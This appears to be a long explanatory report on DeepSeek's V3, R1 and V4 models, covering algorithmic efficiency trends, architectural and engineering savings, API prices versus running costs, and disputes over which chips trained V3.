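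If efficiency gains depend on scale, their measured rate also depends on the baseline model. For example, a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, appears to become 63% more efficient a year when compared with an LSTM. This is because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, and it would happen even if nothing new was invented between the first model and the last. The same models are always about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so measured against that baseline, the rate of progress is zero.

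This weakens the case that V3 was on trend. According to Amodei, all of today's models use the Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs cannot have made V3 cheaper than Sonnet. Chinchilla scaling was also two years old when V3 came out. Without these two changes, the historical gain is 2.6x over the whole period, far too slow to predict a large saving in one year. Gundlach has noted in an online discussion that neither his study nor the one by Ho and colleagues covers inventions made after the first half of 2023, such as the attention mechanism that DeepSeek used in V3.

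Mertens and colleagues' results partly restore Amodei's case. They studied models from late 2022 onward, long after Transformers became standard, and still found shared progress of roughly 3.5x a year. At that rate, with Amodei's other assumptions, the expected saving is 7x and the remainder lies between 0.5 and 1.3. However, their rate comes from a single popular test, and developers can train models to do well on a test without improving them as much at other work.

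In September 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues replied to Gundlach and colleagues in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They accept that past progress strongly favored large models and that a formula multiplying algorithmic efficiency by compute is therefore wrong. But they suggest that this bias may result from rapid growth in compute. Developers who expect bigger compute budgets each year look for methods that work well on big budgets and have little reason to look for methods that only help small ones. Developers short of compute might have found different methods, as academic laboratories do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues did not test this idea with an experiment. If they are right, the small gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured at low compute reflect what researchers chose to work on and are weak evidence of what was possible.

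### Why a steady trend can look like a jump

Steady progress looks sudden to people who rarely check on it. At 4x a year, the cost of a given capability falls by about 11% a month, which hardly makes news. RAND described V3 as a GPT-4-level model, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, 21 months earlier. At that rate, the cost would have fallen by 91% in the meantime. Someone who had not paid attention since GPT-4 came out would have seen the whole reduction at once and credited it to the company in the headline.

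Amodei said in an interview with ChinaTalk that many of the people alarmed by DeepSeek had not been following the technology and had missed the earlier steps. He thought they were paying attention now because the company was Chinese, and that some may have relied on a stereotype of cheap Chinese goods.

Earlier cost reductions were also hard to see. According to Amodei, companies usually spend their efficiency gains on better models, so the cost of the newest model keeps rising even as the cost of any given capability falls. American developers released smaller, cheaper models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, but rarely published training costs. For many readers, V3's $5.576 million was the first training cost they had seen in years, so they had no series of earlier figures to compare it with.

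Some jumps are real, however. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability, found strong evidence of acceleration in three, and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that the early gain from reasoning was equivalent to using about 10x more pretraining compute on some mathematics and science tests, but answers cost much more to generate. R1 was part of that jump, which OpenAI had started with o1 four months earlier. Gundlach and colleagues describe long stretches of small refinements between rare large changes, and a single yearly rate averages over both.

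### What the trend leaves unexplained

A rate of algorithmic progress gives the size of an expected saving but doesn't explain what caused it. Cunningham and colleagues compare it to how economists measure productivity. Economists calculate how much of a country's growth comes from more workers and machines, and call the rest productivity. AI researchers likewise calculate how much of a model's improvement comes from more compute, and call the rest algorithmic progress. Saying that V3 was cheap because of the trend therefore means only that other developers were making similar savings, for whatever reasons.

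Those reasons may have little to do with algorithms. Ho observes that at 10x a year, V3 should have been a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which is nearly six years older, although their designs are not that different. He suspects that most of the gain comes from better training data, including text written by other models. When a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation, researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so the saving looks like algorithmic progress. V3 could therefore match the trend exactly and still owe much of its low cost to distillation, because the trend already includes other developers' savings from it.

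The low cost of DeepSeek's final run is not in itself a sign that the company hid compute, because most of the rates in the table predict a saving about as large as the one it reported, or larger. DeepSeek still deserves credit for its engineering, since costs fall along the curve only when somebody comes up with innovations. Amodei called V3 an expected point on the curve and, in the same essay, praised its "genuine and impressive innovations".

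## What DeepSeek's architecture and engineering contributed

DeepSeek attributes V3's low cost to design and engineering. Of the five techniques that matter most, three made the final training run cheaper: mixture of experts, 8-bit arithmetic, and a schedule that lets chips exchange data while they calculate. The other two, latent attention and multi-token prediction, mainly make the finished model cheaper or faster to run, so they explain little of why that run cost only $5.576 million. Most of the measurements come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), adds comparisons with other models.

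| Technique | Cost it cuts | Size of the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Compute, in training and inference | 250 billion operations per training token, against 394 billion for Qwen 72B and 2,448 billion for Llama 405B |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Training time and memory | At most 2x faster |
| Overlapping communication with calculation | Training time | At most about 2x faster |
| Latent attention | Memory in inference | 70 KB of stored context per token, against 328 KB for Qwen 72B and 516 KB for Llama 405B |
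| Multi-token prediction | Inference time | 1.8x faster output |

### Mixture of experts

A conventional, or dense, language model uses all its parameters on every token. In V3, most of the parameters belong to small networks called experts, with 256 of them in each of 58 layers. In each of these layers, a scoring function called a router picks eight experts for each token, and one additional expert processes every token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

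V3 has 18 times as many parameters as it uses for each token, but mixture of experts didn't cut its training compute by a factor of 18. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would probably be better than V3, so the saving should be measured against a dense model that performs equally well. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) offers a formula for this, fitted to training experiments. It predicts a saving of more than 7x at 10²² FLOP for a model that activates 3.1% of its experts, the same share as V3 (8 of 256). The predicted saving grows with compute, and V3 used about 330 times as much. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) gives an example of a much smaller saving, 40% or 1.7x, at 10²⁰ FLOP. Neither study tested a model as large as V3, but even a 1.7x saving would be a substantial part of V3's advantage.

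These savings are in FLOP. The saving in chip time is smaller, because mixture-of-experts models use chips less efficiently.

### Slow links and 8-bit arithmetic

DeepSeek spread the experts over many chips, so most tokens had to travel to other chips and back in each of the 58 layers. Epoch AI estimated that sending the tokens to their experts would alone take 11 days if all the traffic went over the network between servers. With the return trips and the second pass through the model that training requires, communication could have taken longer than the 55-day pretraining run.

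DeepSeek reduced the delay from moving data between chips in two ways. It limited how many servers each token could be sent to, which kept more of the traffic on the links inside each server. Those links are less than half as fast for the H800 as for the H100, but still much faster than the network between servers. DeepSeek also wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, in which the chips calculate on one batch of text while they exchange data for another. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, communication would otherwise have taken about as long as calculation, so overlapping the two completely would halve the training time.

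DualPipe feeds text through the model from both ends at once, which requires two copies of the parameters. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, cite later work showing that this two-way design was unnecessary.

The third saving came from using shorter numbers. Developers commonly train models with 16-bit numbers, but 8-bit numbers take up half the memory, and an H800 can multiply them twice as fast. Rounding errors can build up with shorter numbers, so DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale, regularly moved running totals into a 32-bit format, and kept sensitive parts such as attention and the router at higher precision. In trials on smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss in a 16-bit run.

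Multiplying the time savings from 8-bit calculation and from overlapping calculation with communication exaggerates their combined effect. Suppose that calculation in 8-bit takes one hour and communication also takes one hour. If they overlap fully, the job takes one hour. In 16-bit, calculation takes two hours, so the job takes two hours with overlapping and three without. Together, the two techniques make the job three times faster, rather than the four times that multiplying would suggest. On these assumptions, V3's final run would have cost at most about $17 million without either technique.

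The real saving was probably smaller. V3 ran at about 23% of the H800's maximum 8-bit speed, which equals 46% of its maximum 16-bit speed, so a 16-bit run could in principle have been as fast. Much of the work on communication also went into solving a problem that mixture of experts had created. The export rules may have helped prompt this work, which achieved an ordinary level of chip use for an unusually demanding design.

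### Techniques that make the model cheaper to run

A model generates each new token using information from the earlier ones, through a process called attention. It stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token, the keys and the values, to avoid recalculating them. In a long conversation, these lists take up a lot of memory, which limits how many users a chip can serve at once.

Attention has many parallel parts, called heads. In the standard design, each head stores its own keys and values. Latent attention compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one short list of numbers. If each key and each value contains d numbers, a standard layer with V3's 128 heads stores 2 × 128 × d = 256d numbers per token. Latent attention stores 4.5d, or 98% less.

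Few competitors still used the standard design, in which each attention head stores its own keys and values. Qwen 72B and Llama 405B let groups of heads share them, and V3 stores 79% less key and value data per token than Qwen and 86% less than Llama. The best-known figure, a 93% reduction, comes from DeepSeek's paper on V2 and is relative to the company's own earlier model. These percentages are all correct, but they use different baselines.

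Latent attention saves memory by doing more arithmetic. Epoch AI calculates that V3 uses as much compute on attention as on the rest of the model once a text reaches about 5,000 tokens. Llama 3 70B reaches that point at about 50,000 tokens.

Multi-token prediction trains the model to predict the token after next as well as the next one. When the trained model answers a request, it can guess the second token early and check the guess in its next step. DeepSeek found that 85% to 90% of these guesses were right, so each step produced almost 1.9 tokens. Allowing for the time spent guessing, output was 1.8 times faster.

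### What the ablation experiments measured

DeepSeek published ablation experiments for some of these techniques. For multi-token prediction, it trained pairs of models that differed only in that feature. Each model in the larger pair had 228.7 billion parameters and was trained on 540 billion tokens. Multi-token prediction raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 44.5% to 53.7%, but the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly from 67.5% to 66.6%. Most other scores improved. Wang and Kantarcioglu note that the comparison leaves out the extra training time the technique requires.

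A second experiment tested how V3 divides work among its experts. If the router sends too much work to a few experts, the chips running them are overloaded while others sit idle. The usual remedy is to penalize uneven routing during training, but the penalty can make the model worse. V3 mostly avoids the penalty by slightly lowering the scores of overloaded experts and raising those of underused ones when the router chooses among them. Models trained this way did better on most tests than models trained with the penalty. The larger pair of models again had 228.7 billion parameters and this time trained on 578 billion tokens.

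The V2 paper compared types of attention and found that latent attention performed better than the standard design while storing far less data. Wang and Kantarcioglu find this surprising, since compression discards information. They suspect the gain came from a change DeepSeek made at the same time to how the model tracks each token's position. DeepSeek reported no separate test of that change. Epoch AI was also unsure how far to trust V2's results.

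None of these experiments gives a compute multiplier, because they compare scores after the same amount of training text, not the compute needed to reach the same score. The largest test model also had only a third of V3's parameters and was trained on 4% as much text. Gundlach and colleagues found that some gains change greatly with scale, so results from small models may not carry over to larger ones.

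### The comparison with Llama 3

Comparing V3 with another company's finished model avoids the problem of scale. Meta's Llama 3 70B, a dense model, took about twice as much compute as V3 and scored lower. The two models were trained on similar amounts of text, so nearly all of the difference in compute comes from the number of parameters in use, which is 70 billion for Llama and 37 billion for V3. Because V3 also scored higher, its full advantage was greater than 2x.

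Architecture explains only part of that advantage. Epoch AI suspected that better data also helped, but outsiders cannot check because DeepSeek did not release its training text. Llama 3 was also eight months older. At Amodei's rate of 4x a year, eight months of normal progress would bring a 2.5x gain, though that progress includes architectural inventions like V3's.

OpenAI and Anthropic were also more demanding rivals to measure against than Meta. Epoch AI's best guess in early 2025 was that DeepSeek remained about six months behind them in software efficiency. Both companies publish little about their designs, so the public could see DeepSeek's techniques but not theirs.

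### Whether V3 escaped the scaling laws

Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's size, training text and compute to its performance. If DeepSeek-V3 had broken them, forecasts of how much compute AI needs would have to change. In *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, Press (2025) checked whether ordinary formulas could reproduce V3's reported cost.

Press, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, started from the Chinchilla rule that a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. For V3's 671 billion parameters, the rule gives 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used. Using his formulas, he predicted 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, against the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. He concluded that V3 "does not somehow evade previous scaling laws" but occupies an especially favorable place within them.

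The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers derived the 20-token rule from dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. For the 37 billion parameters that V3 uses on each token, the rule gives 740 billion tokens, a twentieth of the actual number. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) argues that scaling laws for dense models are not enough to design models like V3, so the agreement on tokens may be a coincidence. The agreement on GPU-hours mostly repeats Epoch AI's earlier check of the V3 figure.

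Press also acknowledges that his formulas do not address performance, and V3 surprised people because it performed so well for its cost. Research on mixture of experts is more relevant to that question. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) examines when extra experts mainly change the constants in a scaling law and leave its exponents alone. In that case, the design reduces the compute needed for every level of performance by a fixed fraction, but each further improvement still requires the same proportional increase in compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* instead finds that the fraction saved grows with compute. Neither result implies that developers who adopt the design will stop benefiting from more chips.

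### Credit for the wrong model and the wrong year

R1 made DeepSeek famous, so many people credited R1's training method with savings that DeepSeek had already made in V3. Epoch AI noticed that public discussion often confused V3's pretraining with R1's reinforcement learning. R1's total cost was low almost entirely because V3's cost was low.

R1's training method greatly reduced the memory needed for reinforcement learning. An older form uses a second network to estimate how good an answer is likely to be, while DeepSeek's method drops that network and compares each answer with the average of a group of answers to the same question. But everything DeepSeek added for R1 cost only $294,000, so even a large saving there would hardly have changed the total cost. R1 also depended on a strong base model, because reinforcement learning works much better when the model already finds correct answers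 often and so has more successes to learn from.

Many of the techniques were also older than the headlines suggested. Researchers introduced mixture of experts in 1991. DeepSeek published its own version, with many small experts, in January 2024, and introduced latent attention with V2 that May. V3's multi-token prediction drew on a 2024 paper by other researchers. V3's main new contributions were its method of balancing work among the experts, DualPipe, and 8-bit training at such a large scale.

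No single technique explains the result. Mixture of experts probably saved the most compute, but without the work on communication, it would have left chips waiting for data. Latent attention, often the most praised of the five techniques, mainly reduces the cost of serving users.

### V4 and V4.1

DeepSeek put even more of its effort into inference with its 2026 models. V3 could handle texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and the new models can handle a million, enough for an AI agent to work through a long task. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two of these models. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, and V4-Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion.

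Both models save memory by merging the stored context of several tokens into one entry. Some layers merge a few tokens at a time, then read only the most relevant entries. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry and read them all. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), an outside study that ran V4-Flash, counts 21 layers of the first kind, each of which selects 512 entries. In the 20 layers of the second kind, each entry covers 128 tokens, so a million tokens shrink to about 7,800 entries. The models also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, since these usually matter most.

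At a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the compute per token and 10% of the memory for stored context that V3.2, a 2025 update of V3, needs. V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%. These are DeepSeek's own estimates for the longest texts, where attention takes up most of the compute. On short texts the saving must be much smaller, and V4-Pro may even need more compute than V3.2 because it uses more parameters for each token.

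V4 also stores its experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers. This saves memory, but current chips don't calculate any faster with them. DeepSeek estimates that future chips could be a third more efficient. A new method speeds up inference on current chips by overlapping communication with calculation. It handles the experts in small groups and starts calculating as soon as each group's data arrives. In DeepSeek's tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, it made typical inference 1.5 to 1.73 times faster than running the two steps separately.

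Despite these savings, pretraining V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly three times as much as V3, because it had 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek used better methods to build a larger model, as Amodei had described American companies doing.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) further reduces the compute and memory needed for long texts. Agents read far more than they write, so the model processes most of a prompt with only the first 20 of its 40 layers, which nearly halves the compute for reading. Groups of layers share one stored context, kept in 4-bit numbers that take up roughly half the space of V4's 8-bit ones. Together these changes reduce the main context store to 890 bytes per token, a quarter of V4-Flash's and about a 79th of V3's. For a text of 128,000 tokens, V3 needs 9 gigabytes and V4.1-Flash about 0.11. Lengthening the text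 from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the compute for each new token by only a quarter, if a 4-bit operation counts as a quarter of a 16-bit one, as DeepSeek assumes.

Outsiders can check much of this, because DeepSeek released the models and the size of the stored context follows from their design. They have to rely more on DeepSeek's account of why the models perform well. In DeepSeek's tests, V4.1-Flash's base model matched V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the parameters. DeepSeek itself attributes part of that result to better training data rather than architecture.

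## Why low prices are a poor guide to cost

Much of DeepSeek's engineering made its models cheaper to run, but the prices it charges developers don't show how much cheaper. R1 went on sale in January 2025 at $2.19 per million output tokens, when OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Each company chose its own price, and neither had to base it on cost, so R1 was not necessarily 27 times as efficient to run as o1.

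### Price, cost, margin and cost per task

The API price is what a developer pays per token. The provider's cost per token is what it spends on chip time to process that token, and its margin is the share of the price left over. Users care most about the cost of a finished task, which also depends on how many tokens the model needs. These quantities can differ widely.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
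| Price per million output tokens | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Provider's cost per million | $1.50 | $2.00 |
| Margin | 25% | 80% |
| Tokens per finished task | 30,000 | 4,000 |
| User's cost per task | 6 cents | 4 cents |
| Provider's cost per task | 4.5 cents | 0.8 cents |

Model A's price per token is a fifth of Model B's, but it generates 7.5 times as many tokens per task, so its users pay 50% more per task. Model A's provider also spends more than five times as much per task as Model B's provider.

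With reasoning models, a lower list price often comes with a higher actual cost, because users pay for the reasoning as well as the answer. In the tests reported by *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning typically made up about 95% of the spending on generated text. Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025), in *DeepSeek Debrief*, found that R1's May 2025 update was more than three times as wordy as Claude. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a study of 336 comparisons between models on particular tasks, in which the model with the lower list price cost more roughly a third of the time.

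The output price alone can also be a poor guide to the cost of an AI agent, because agents are billed for the text they read as well. An agent working on a program rereads the same files many times, though providers charge less for text they have recently processed and kept in a cache. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding tasks at the list prices of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Cached text made up at least 90% of the tokens and between 27% and 38% of the bill, while output made up about 3% of the tokens and at least half of the bill.

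### What R1 cost to run

Epoch AI doubted that R1 was intrinsically much more efficient than o1. It attributed most of the price difference to OpenAI's large margin and thought DeepSeek's margin was very small. Patel and colleagues similarly believed DeepSeek was selling at cost to gain market share.

In March 2025, DeepSeek published figures from 24 hours of serving V3 and R1, which can be used to test both views. According to The Decoder, the models processed 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of them from a cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* lists the prices DeepSeek used to calculate what it would have earned if every customer had paid the R1 rate.

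| | Tokens | R1 price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the cache | 342 billion | $0.14 | $48,000 |
| Other input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,000 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $368,000 |
| **Total** | **776 billion** | | **$562,000** |

DeepSeek put the cost at $87,072, again assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each H800. That would pay for about 1,800 chips running all day. The theoretical revenue was 6.5 times the cost, which DeepSeek expressed as a profit of 545% of cost. Margins are usually stated as a share of revenue, which would make this one 85%.

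On these figures, DeepSeek was selling R1 above cost. Even if the whole $87,072 had gone on generating output, each million output tokens would have cost 52 cents, less than a quarter of R1's price.

DeepSeek's actual revenue was much lower, however, because it charged less for V3, gave discounts at night and let people use its website and app for free. The cost figure also leaves out staff, research and training. DeepSeek may therefore have earned a large margin on each R1 token it sold while making little or no money overall.

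V3's price fits the "at cost" description better than R1's. The two models have the same architecture, so a token should cost about the same to produce with either. Epoch AI gives V3's output price as $1.10 per million tokens, temporarily discounted to $0.30. If DeepSeek's costs were split between input and output in proportion to R1's prices, output would cost about $0.34. The discounted V3 was thus selling at roughly the cost of its chip time, while R1 sold for seven times as much.

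Outsiders have partly confirmed DeepSeek's running cost. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an open version of DeepSeek's serving system that ran on 96 H100 chips and nearly matched the original's reported speed, at a calculated cost of $0.20 per million output tokens. That figure is for a system running at full speed, and a commercial service also has to pay for quiet hours. DeepSeek reduces that expense by moving chips to research and training at night.

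### How much of the gap was OpenAI's margin

DeepSeek's disclosure makes it harder to explain the whole price gap between R1 and o1 by margins. If R1 had sold at cost and o1 had cost the same to run, OpenAI would have charged 27 times its cost. But R1 cost 52 cents or less, so equal running costs would mean that OpenAI charged at least 115 times its cost. It seems more likely that o1 also cost more to run.

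Markups could still explain most of the price gap. The price ratio of 27 is the cost ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two companies' markups. If o1 cost less than about five times as much per token to run as R1, the difference in markups was the larger factor. OpenAI has not published o1's running cost, so nobody outside the company can determine which factor was larger.

OpenAI's later prices suggest that its margin on o1 was large. Zhou and colleagues reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had recently cut the price of its flagship model by 80%. Engineering improvements may explain part of the cut, but a company can rarely afford one that large unless it was charging far more than cost. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lists o3, o1's more capable successor, at $8 per million output tokens in September 2026. OpenAI was still charging $60 for o1, twenty months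 after R1 came out.

A month before R1 appeared, Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model that was cheaper than R1 and could handle longer texts. Patel and colleagues note that it beat R1 on the benchmarks Google reported, though Google reported only three. They doubt that Google was selling it at cost. They attribute the alarm over R1, and the lack of alarm over Google's model, to Google's weak marketing, a poor user experience and surprise that a Chinese company had done so well. Anyone who took R1's price as proof of a uniquely Chinese breakthrough in efficiency had overlooked Google's model.

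### Cheap tokens and slow service

A provider can also lower its cost per token by giving worse service. Chips produce tokens more cheaply when they work on many users' requests at once, but each user then waits longer. Zhou and colleagues found that DeepSeek grouped so many requests together that R1 users waited many seconds for the first word of an answer and then received about 25 tokens a second. DeepSeek also limited R1 to 64,000 tokens of context, which made it less useful for large programs.

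Because R1 is free to download, other companies sell access to the same model, and their prices show what better service cost. In May 2025, Microsoft charged 2.5 times as much as DeepSeek for an R1 that started answering 25 seconds sooner. Other providers offered almost no delay for $2 to $4 per million tokens, counting three input tokens for each output token. Some matched DeepSeek's price and offered more than 2.5 times the context. According to Zhou and colleagues, DeepSeek accepted slow service to keep as many chips as possible for research. Part of its low running cost therefore came from making users wait, which had nothing to do with the model's design.

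### The US government's cost comparisons

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, has twice compared what users pay for DeepSeek's models and for American ones. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". This was based on a comparison of two models on 13 benchmarks, in which an American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1, DeepSeek's best at the time, for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

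That result contradicts the belief that DeepSeek was always the cheapest choice, but a comparison of one pair of models cannot support a claim about DeepSeek's models in general. The announcement, in which the Commerce Secretary declared that "American AI dominates", also had a political purpose.

CAISI's second test, published in May 2026 in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, had a different result. CAISI excluded American models that performed much worse than V4-Pro or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It then compared the average cost of the tasks that both models solved. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

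Measuring the cost of finished tasks was the right approach, but CAISI partly undermined it by first excluding models with expensive tokens, which can still be cheap to use if they need few of them. The result was also out of date three weeks later, when DeepSeek confirmed that V4-Pro would permanently cost a quarter of the price CAISI had used. At that price, V4-Pro would have been between 65% and 88% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on all seven benchmarks, assuming GPT-5.4 mini's price had not changed.

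Sometimes DeepSeek's advantage is large by either measure. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Artificial Analysis estimated the average cost per test at 3 cents for DeepSeek's V4-Flash, $3.15 for Claude Fable 5, and $1.86 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are costs to the user and don't measure what any of the companies spent.

### V4's prices and the supply of Huawei chips

In 2026, DeepSeek changed its prices far more often than its architecture.

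| Price per million output tokens | V4-Pro | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, April | $3.48 | $0.28 |
| After the permanent cut, May | $0.87 | $0.28 |
| From August 16, off-peak | $1.98 | $0.66 |
| From August 16, peak hours | $3.96 | $1.32 |
| V4.1-Flash, September, off-peak | Replaced by V4.1-Flash | $0.60 |
| V4.1-Flash, September, peak hours | Replaced by V4.1-Flash | $1.20 |

At launch, OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic $25 for the same amount of output, according to Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*. But V4-Pro was expensive by DeepSeek's own standards, at 12 times the price of V4-Flash, although it uses less than four times as many parameters for each token. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* reported that DeepSeek blamed the high price on "constraints in high-end compute capacity". DeepSeek expected the price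 to fall sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems became available in larger numbers.

Within a month, DeepSeek made a temporary 75% discount on V4-Pro permanent. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026) reports that more Huawei chips may have been the reason, but that DeepSeek did not say so. Analysts quoted in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* pointed to cheaper hardware, better engineering and a wish to lock developers in. Caixin's *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms* (2026) linked the timing to DeepSeek's search for investors.

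By the end of June, DeepSeek had announced a surcharge for peak hours (Jiang, 2026, *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*). It raised its prices again in August, when it released the finished version of V4-Pro. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines peak hours as 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time, Monday to Friday, which matches the Chinese working day. A chip does not become twice as expensive to run at 9 a.m., so the doubled price must reflect demand for a limited supply. Someone who judged running costs by price would have concluded that the cost of running V4-Pro fell by three quarters in the spring and then, by late summer, more than quadrupled at peak hours.

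The September prices partly reflect engineering. DeepSeek (2026) attributed V4.1-Flash's lower prices to its more efficient architecture. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026) reports off-peak rates 57% below V4-Flash's August rate for cached input, but only 9% below it for output. That pattern fits a design that saves mainly on stored context. But the new prices were lower only relative to an increase that DeepSeek had made less than a month earlier. All of them were higher than V4-Flash's prices before August, and the output price was more than double.

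DeepSeek's latest disclosure gives revenue, but calculating the margin would also require the hourly cost of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 1 the company published two hours of operating data for V4.1-Flash on these chips, with revenue of about 118 yuan (roughly $17) per chip per hour. DeepSeek's theoretical revenue from March 2025 works out at about $13 per H800 per hour.

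## Whether hidden chips explain the result

DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. Many skeptics answered that the company had hidden chips, but they meant different things. Some thought the final training run used more chips than DeepSeek reported. Others thought DeepSeek had a far larger fleet than the public assumed, or that it had evaded US export controls. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and only a misreported final run would make the $5.576 million training cost wrong.

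| Claim | What it would explain | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The final run used more chips than reported | Why V3 looked so cheap | Signs that the reported GPU-hours could not have done the work |
| DeepSeek had a far larger fleet than people assumed | How a small company could test so many ideas | Purchase records or data on its data centers |
| DeepSeek obtained chips illegally or used them remotely | How it got compute despite the export controls | Invoices, serial numbers or a court case that identifies DeepSeek as the buyer |

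Secretly using better chips would have changed the cost of training V3 less than people might expect. An H800 calculates as fast as an H100, so training on smuggled H100s might have taken only somewhat fewer GPU-hours, at a somewhat higher price per hour. Smuggling would have been a serious matter for the export controls, but V3 would still have been cheap to train.

### Which chips trained V3

DeepSeek's word alone cannot settle the question, because the company would have had a reason to lie. As CSIS points out, it was never legal to sell H100s to China, so admitting to using them would have meant confessing to a crime under US law.

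Epoch AI checked the arithmetic and found that the reported GPU-hours were enough to train V3, but the check would give the same result for any two chips that calculate at the same speed. V3's design is a better clue to which chips DeepSeek used. CSIS cites the industry analyst Ben Thompson, who noticed that many of DeepSeek's improvements suit chips with slow links. A company planning to train on H100s would have had less reason to develop them.

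This evidence has limits. Some of DeepSeek's work reduced traffic on the network between servers, which can also slow a cluster of H100s. CSIS concludes that DeepSeek probably had many H800s, enough to train a model like V3, but it does not rule out other chips. It also mentions Chinese media reports that DeepSeek trained R1 on H100s. DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* that it trained R1 on 512 H800s.

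Nvidia backed DeepSeek's account in June 2025. "Our review indicates that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100," a spokesman said, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. Nvidia was well placed to know, but it also had an interest in the answer, because proof of smuggling would strengthen the case for tighter limits on its sales.

In a January 2026 letter, the House Select Committee on China (2026) quoted internal Nvidia records it had obtained, which put V3's training at 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours. The records may not independently confirm that figure, because the quoted sentence also appears word for word in the abstract of DeepSeek's own paper on V3, and Nvidia's staff may have copied it from there.

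The committee's argument is better evidence than the record that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. The committee accused Nvidia's engineers of helping DeepSeek get nearly the best performance in the industry out of those chips, which only makes sense if DeepSeek used them to train V3. The committee is one of DeepSeek's harshest critics and had no reason to support the company's account.

DeepSeek later admitted that it had first tried R1's training method on A100s. This changed little, because *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (McKenna, 2025) had already mentioned the company's A100s a week after R1's release.

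### How 50,000 Hopper chips became 50,000 H100s

The best-known number in the debate came from Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, an American supplier of training data. In January 2025, he told CNBC that his "understanding" was that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which it could not talk about because of the export controls. McKenna reports that Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview.

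On January 31, Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s. They warned that this was not the same as 50,000 H100s. Wang's figure of 50,000 H100s may have been a garbled form of an earlier SemiAnalysis estimate, or may have come from a separate source.

Amodei drew the same distinction in his essay on export controls. He treated the 50,000 figure as an unconfirmed report of a mix of chips. He wrote that any H100s must have been smuggled, but that the H800s had probably arrived while they were legal to export, and that Nvidia could still sell H20s to China.

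CSIS gives SemiAnalysis's full breakdown, which the table converts into H100 equivalents by arithmetic speed. An H20 does only about 15% as many operations per second as an H100.

| Chip | Estimated number | Equivalent in H100s | Legal to sell to China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Never |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | For part of 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | Until April 2025 |
| **Total** | **50,000** | **24,500** | |

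Calling all of these chips H100s overstated the fleet's training power by roughly a factor of two. It also made the whole stock look illegal, though DeepSeek could have bought most of it legally.

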